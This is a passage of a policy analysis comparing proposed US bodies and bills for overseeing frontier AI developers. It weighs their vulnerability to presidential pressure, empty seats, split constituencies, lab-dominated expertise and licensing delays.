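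A member must leave if they break the board's conflict-of-interest policy or if the commerce secretary bars them from seeing classified information. The secretary must decide on access within 60 days of each first appointment, and the bill gives no criteria for the decision. In practice, the secretary could veto anyone picked by the other officials or by the board itself.

The board's job is to recommend good practice and to develop a way of deciding which capabilities pose a serious risk. The second task is important because the bill defines a frontier model by those capabilities. Anyone who releases such a model must give the NSA access to it, including its weights, at least 21 days beforehand. The NSA can test the model and offer security advice, but the bill does not let it forbid the release. A company that releases a model without giving the NSA this access has seven days to withdraw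 the model and provide it. After that, the company faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

### Bills that give one official the power to stop a release

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the bills. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July as H.R. 9925, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who writes the rules and licenses private "independent verification organisations" to check the largest developers. In the July version, the commerce secretary appoints this official, as a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also states. Trahan's November revision requires the Senate to confirm the appointment.

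The July text sets out the following procedure:

1. A developer must hire a licensed verifier if, over the past three years, it took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.
2. The verifier reports at least every six months, and it sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe what it is doing about any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
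4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
5. The secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company.

A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order but does not need their agreement. A final order must include the facts behind it, and every order must state the conditions for lifting it.

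Two more bills appeared around the start of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with Trahan's revised bill. All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, whereas Obernolte and Trahan's first draft included a three-year override.

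| Bill | Who tests the models | Who can stop a release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Commerce secretary | The company may release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary | The company may release a model that meets federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The regulator that grants approvals | The company may not release |

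Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It would let the federal testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that, although the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

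The FRONTIER Act would hardly be faster. If the July version became law on 1 February 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 31 July to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so they might not need one until the end of July 2028. Verification under one bill and federal standards under the other would therefore start at about the same time.

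The sponsors disagree with the industry over who should write the standards. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican of the three, stressed clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work. In a coalition letter that ARI published in September, the signatories also objected that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. By that measure the FRONTIER Act falls short because, as Hashim and colleagues point out, it contains no binding federal safety standards. Its supporters put more weight on its audits. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its auditing provisions, but wanted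 some changes to the text.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, and Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases, so the leak gave critics a reason to question how closely the company's lobbying matched its public position.

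### Sunstein's commission

Sunstein proposes an AI Regulatory Commission with a chair and, ideally, five members. He prefers a commission to a single head because several members would deliberate more and bring more points of view. The commission could write rules after weighing their costs and benefits, demand reports from companies, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might also have to publish a report on AI's dangers within its first 90 days. Courts would review the fines and rules, and probably the emergency orders.

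He leaves open whether companies should need a licence and whether they should fund the commission. He also sets no party limit, quorum or qualifications for members. He calls his notes preliminary, and they are best read as a list of powers that still needs membership rules.

### Private and mixed bodies

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a FINRA-style standards body whose board would reserve places for independent technical experts and open-source developers, but does not say how many. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, whether open or closed and regardless of country of origin. Other models would be exempt.

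At first, labs would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger were serious enough. It would probably need explicit authority from Congress to do this, because competitors who agree to hold back their products usually risk breaking competition law.

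Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the similar plan that the White House was reviewing in July, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. They think a body of this kind could work, but that its tests of frontier models would soon produce national security secrets, which FINRA's inspections of brokerages never have. A body with early access to every lab's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

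The proposal would separate three functions. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, possibly through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Evaluation would be separate from both. The proposal compares labs that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

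Gadinis's accounting-style standards board would also stand apart from the labs, under a foundation.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision instead of the institution. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use this ability. The paper proposes a named person behind every consequential decision and an outside supervisor, neither paid nor commanded by the lab, with authority to stop a system. It sets out stages in which a lab first publishes who holds each power, then signs a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop it, and finally a law makes the arrangement permanent. For now, it calls only for publication.

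Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that a person, not a committee, own each decision. This is a problem for anyone who wants a commission, because each of five commissioners can blame the other four. A commission could largely meet this objection by publishing how each member voted and why. The FRONTIER Act meets it more directly, since everyone would know that the commerce secretary had made the decision.

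### Four cases

The table shows how each proposal would fare in four situations that have troubled older boards. "Exposed" means the president could get his way through ordinary appointments or dismissals.

| Proposal | The president wants a compliant body | Seats are empty | A constituency splits | Most experts come from the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Risk Board | Exposed: all five selecting officials work for him | The NSA still gets access, but the definition of "frontier" stays vague | The chair and a majority decide which camp fills a vacancy | No cap on members from labs |
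| FRONTIER Act | Exposed, though states can see the reports | An acting official can step in, but verification may never start | No seats to fight over, so camps lobby over thresholds | Labs choose their own verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | Exposed | The secretary keeps emergency powers, but standards may stall | No seats to fight over | The government must recruit evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | Exposed, and he could withhold approvals | Releases stop until someone can approve them | No seats to fight over | Relies on private verifiers |
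| Sunstein's commission | Exposed, but he needs three votes | Depends on the quorum | No reserved seats | Depends on pay and staff |
| Hassabis's standards body | Partly shielded: he can press its federal supervisor | Harmless to labs at first, costly to them later | Open-source seats become a prize | Labs help to write the first tests |
| Council on Foreign Relations plan | Depends on who controls the neutral money | Testing can continue under old standards | Camps can quarrel over tools without controlling standards | Separates the money, but not the people |
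| Gadinis's standards board | Partly shielded: he can withhold recognition | Trustees can fill seats without the Senate | No reserved seats | Members are independent, but auditors need clients |
| Supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* | A contract is outside his control, but a law may not be | Named people inside the lab can still stop a system | No seats to fight over | The lab may not pay the supervisor |

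### A president who wants a compliant regulator

Every government proposal does badly on this test. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss almost anyone who could block a release, and the bills in Congress make little attempt to limit that power. Warner's five selecting officials all serve under the president, so they are less of a check on one another than they appear to be.

A president could also enlarge Warner's board. If *k* of its *n* members oppose him, his officials need to add 2*k* − *n* + 1 allies to outvote them. If seven of eleven members opposed him, four new allies would turn a 7–4 defeat into an 8–7 victory. The bill ties the board's procedures to the federal law on advisory committees, which also requires balanced membership. Opponents could therefore sue, as the medical groups did over Kennedy's vaccine panel, but that case shows how long a lawsuit can take.

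The FRONTIER Act gives the president an easier route, because he needs only the commerce secretary's cooperation. The secretary must explain in writing any decision to suspend a model, but if he or she does nothing after a verifier's warning, there is no order to explain. The secretary could therefore suspend one lab's model and take no action on a warning about another's, and outsiders might see only the suspension.

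The bill's best safeguard against this is the role it gives the states. A state attorney general can opt in to receive the verifiers' reports, including supplemental reports on whether a new problem threatens an imminent catastrophe, so the president could ignore a warning but not easily keep it secret from every state. State attorneys general can also sue developers for violations such as denying a verifier access, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

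They cannot order a dangerous model off the market themselves, however, and the federal government can delay their lawsuits. If the US attorney general sues over the same violations after a state has sued, the state's case has to wait until the federal case is over. A president who wanted to protect a developer could have the attorney general sue and then pursue the case slowly. Congress could limit this delay by letting the state's case resume after, say, six months.

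Sunstein's commission would not be much safer in law, since the president could dismiss its members too. In practice, it would be safer because the president would need three members to go along with him, and any of the others could publish a dissent.

The private bodies are better protected from presidential pressure because the president appoints none of their members, but he could still apply pressure through the agency that supervises a FINRA-style body or recognises the standards of Gadinis's board. A contract between a lab and an outside supervisor is the hardest arrangement for a president to influence, but the lab can also abandon it most easily, for instance by not renewing it when a rival pulls ahead.

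### Empty seats, and rules that never start

Vacancies are easier to handle in a post with one holder than on a commission. Federal law lets the president fill a vacant Senate-confirmed post in a department with an acting official, usually for up to 210 days and for longer while a nomination is pending. This law would probably cover the Under Secretary in Trahan's revised bill, but it doesn't cover most commissioners. The drawback is that the president can choose an acting official the Senate has never examined.

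The more serious weakness of the July FRONTIER Act is that its verification requirement might never apply. Within a year of the law taking effect, large developers must publish safety frameworks and hire auditors to check that they follow them, whether or not anyone holds the Under Secretary's post. But the largest developers don't have to hire a licensed verifier until the Under Secretary has licensed one with room to take on work. An administration that disliked the law could block this requirement without a repeal by leaving the post empty or rejecting every applicant for a license.

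The law could solve this by requiring verification from a fixed date, say 18 months after it took effect. If no licensed verifier existed by then, the federal testing centre would do the work. Developers would then have a reason to want the Under Secretary's office filled, since most would probably prefer to choose their own verifier.

Warner's board has a different timing problem, because most of its seats could fall vacant at once. All its first members would take office within about four months of the bill becoming law, so if they all received full three-year terms, those terms would end at nearly the same time. The bill requires a vote at least 90 days before each term ends, but a divided board might not agree on replacements. The officials who choose the first members could keep the terms from ending together by making some of them shorter, which the bill allows.

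Review would be voluntary at first under Hassabis's plan, so a lab could release its model even if vacancies left the body unable to test it. Once models had to pass review before release, the same vacancies would keep the model off the market. The labs would therefore have little reason to fund the body well at first and a strong reason to do so later. But the compulsory stage begins only when the assessments have proved themselves, and an underfunded body might never get that far. Setting a deadline in law for compulsory review to begin would be safer.

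The agency supervising the body could also have vacancies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider a body that reports to the SEC a reasonable option, but in early December 2026 only two of the SEC's five seats were filled. Even a full private board would need the SEC, or whichever agency Congress chose instead, to approve its rules.

### A constituency that splits

Disputes over seats would most affect Warner's board and Hassabis's, because both recognise particular groups. Suppose an expert from a company that publishes its models' weights leaves Warner's board. The chair has to look for a replacement from the same category, which includes anyone affiliated with a developer. The chair could choose someone from a company that keeps its weights secret, and a majority could approve the choice. The category would have as many members as before, but companies that publish their weights would no longer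 be represented.

Hassabis's plan guarantees the open-source camp a place, which protects it from that kind of substitution. But members of that camp may disagree with each other about expensive tests. A large company that gives away its weights and a small firm that builds on other companies' open models could take different sides, even though both think such models should be legal. His plan does not specify who would choose between them.

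The three bills that rely on a single official have no seats to fight over, so the rival camps would instead fight over which companies the law covers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer needs a verifier only if it passes both financial thresholds. A start-up that had spent $30 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would escape verification, however capable its model, while a company with large sales and an older model might still need a verifier.

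The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them. This suits companies near a threshold, which always have a reason to lobby for a higher one. If better training methods make it possible to build dangerous models with fewer than the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, only Congress can extend the bill to cover them.

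Hassabis's definition would handle this better because it depends on what a model can do, not on how much it cost. But it would let whoever writes the benchmarks decide which models are covered, and a camp that gained influence over the tests could design them to exclude its own models. Congress could instead cover any model that passes either a computing threshold or a capability test, so that a developer would have to avoid both to escape coverage.

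### When the labs employ most of the experts

Each proposal needs people who can test a frontier model, and none would do much to increase their number. Warner's bill lets lab employees serve on the board if they disclose their interests and stay out of votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". That rule would keep an employee out of a decision about one company's model. It would probably not stop them from helping to decide, for the whole industry, which capabilities count as dangerous, even though that decision could save their employer millions.

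The FRONTIER Act's verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary can revoke the licence of one that loses its independence. But the bill lets the developer choose its verifier. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers and each has a 30% chance of being lenient, independently of the others. If the Under Secretary assigned one at random, the developer would have a 30% chance of getting a lenient verifier. If the developer could find out which were lenient and pick one, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

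The bill contains several defences against this. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, and a verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But licensed verifiers are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries they caused through wilful misconduct. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job, since few firms could survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster, but it also removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful. Letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers would be an easy improvement.

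The sponsors evidently expect problems here. Under their bill, Congress's auditor, the GAO, would report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry.

The SAFE AI Act takes testing away from private firms and puts government evaluators inside the labs. They could watch a model develop instead of receiving a finished one, which would make it harder for a lab to submit only its best results. The NRC similarly keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but limits how long each may stay at one site because inspectors can grow too close to the staff they work with for years. AI evaluators would face the same risk, along with the temptation of a much better-paid job at the lab.

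Hassabis admits that the labs would have to help design the early tests. He wants his standards body to develop secret tests later, so that labs cannot train their models to pass them. With industry money, the body might hire the experts it needs faster than it could on government salaries. The Council on Foreign Relations plan would keep that money away from the people who define safety, but another funder would have to pay them enough to stay. If Congress provided the funding through an annual vote, the people setting the standards would depend on politicians instead of the labs.

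### Would a licensing body halt the technology?

Opponents of licensing argue that a body like the NRC would slow the development of AI, as they believe the NRC slowed nuclear power. The history gives them some support. In 2012 the commission authorised the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. A regulator has a reason to be slow if it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products.

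But the commission was only one cause of the decline. Utilities' orders for reactors had peaked before it opened in 1975, and demand for electricity then grew more slowly than they had forecast. Construction costs also rose, partly because of safety rules and partly because of poor management. More recent events suggest that the commission's instructions matter as much as its form. After Congress and Trump told it to license reactors faster, the same five-member body began rewriting its rules to do so.

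The charge also applies to only some of the proposals. A body can hold up every model only if companies need its approval before release, as they would under the MONITOR Act and in the later stage of Hassabis's plan. Under the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, the government would have to step in to stop a particular model. Jacobs describes the emergency power in her bill as "targeted" and meant for serious and immediate danger. Sunstein has not decided whether his commission should grant licences.

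Where companies do need approval, a licensing body can cause delays simply because it has too little capacity, even if it isn't hostile to AI. Suppose it can review three models at once and each review takes 60 days. It can finish about 18 reviews a year. If developers submit 30 models that year, 12 will still be waiting at the end of it, and a company that joins the queue then will wait eight months for its review to begin. Cutting the review time to 30 days would raise capacity to about 36 reviews a year, enough to review all 30 models.

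The number of submissions depends on whether an updated model needs a new licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification", such as a new feature that makes a fresh risk assessment necessary, requires only a new public report. If a licensing law treated such modifications as new models, the queue in the example could grow several times longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing the time it takes to build a system alongside the time it takes to check it. Congress could tell from a growing gap that the licensing body needed more staff or fewer models to review.

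By October 2026, the United States no longer had a market in which companies could release what they liked, though critics of licensing sometimes use such a market as their comparison. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that officials had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's approach into law. Under that act, a company would at least know that it needed approval, which Anthropic did not know when it released Fable 5.
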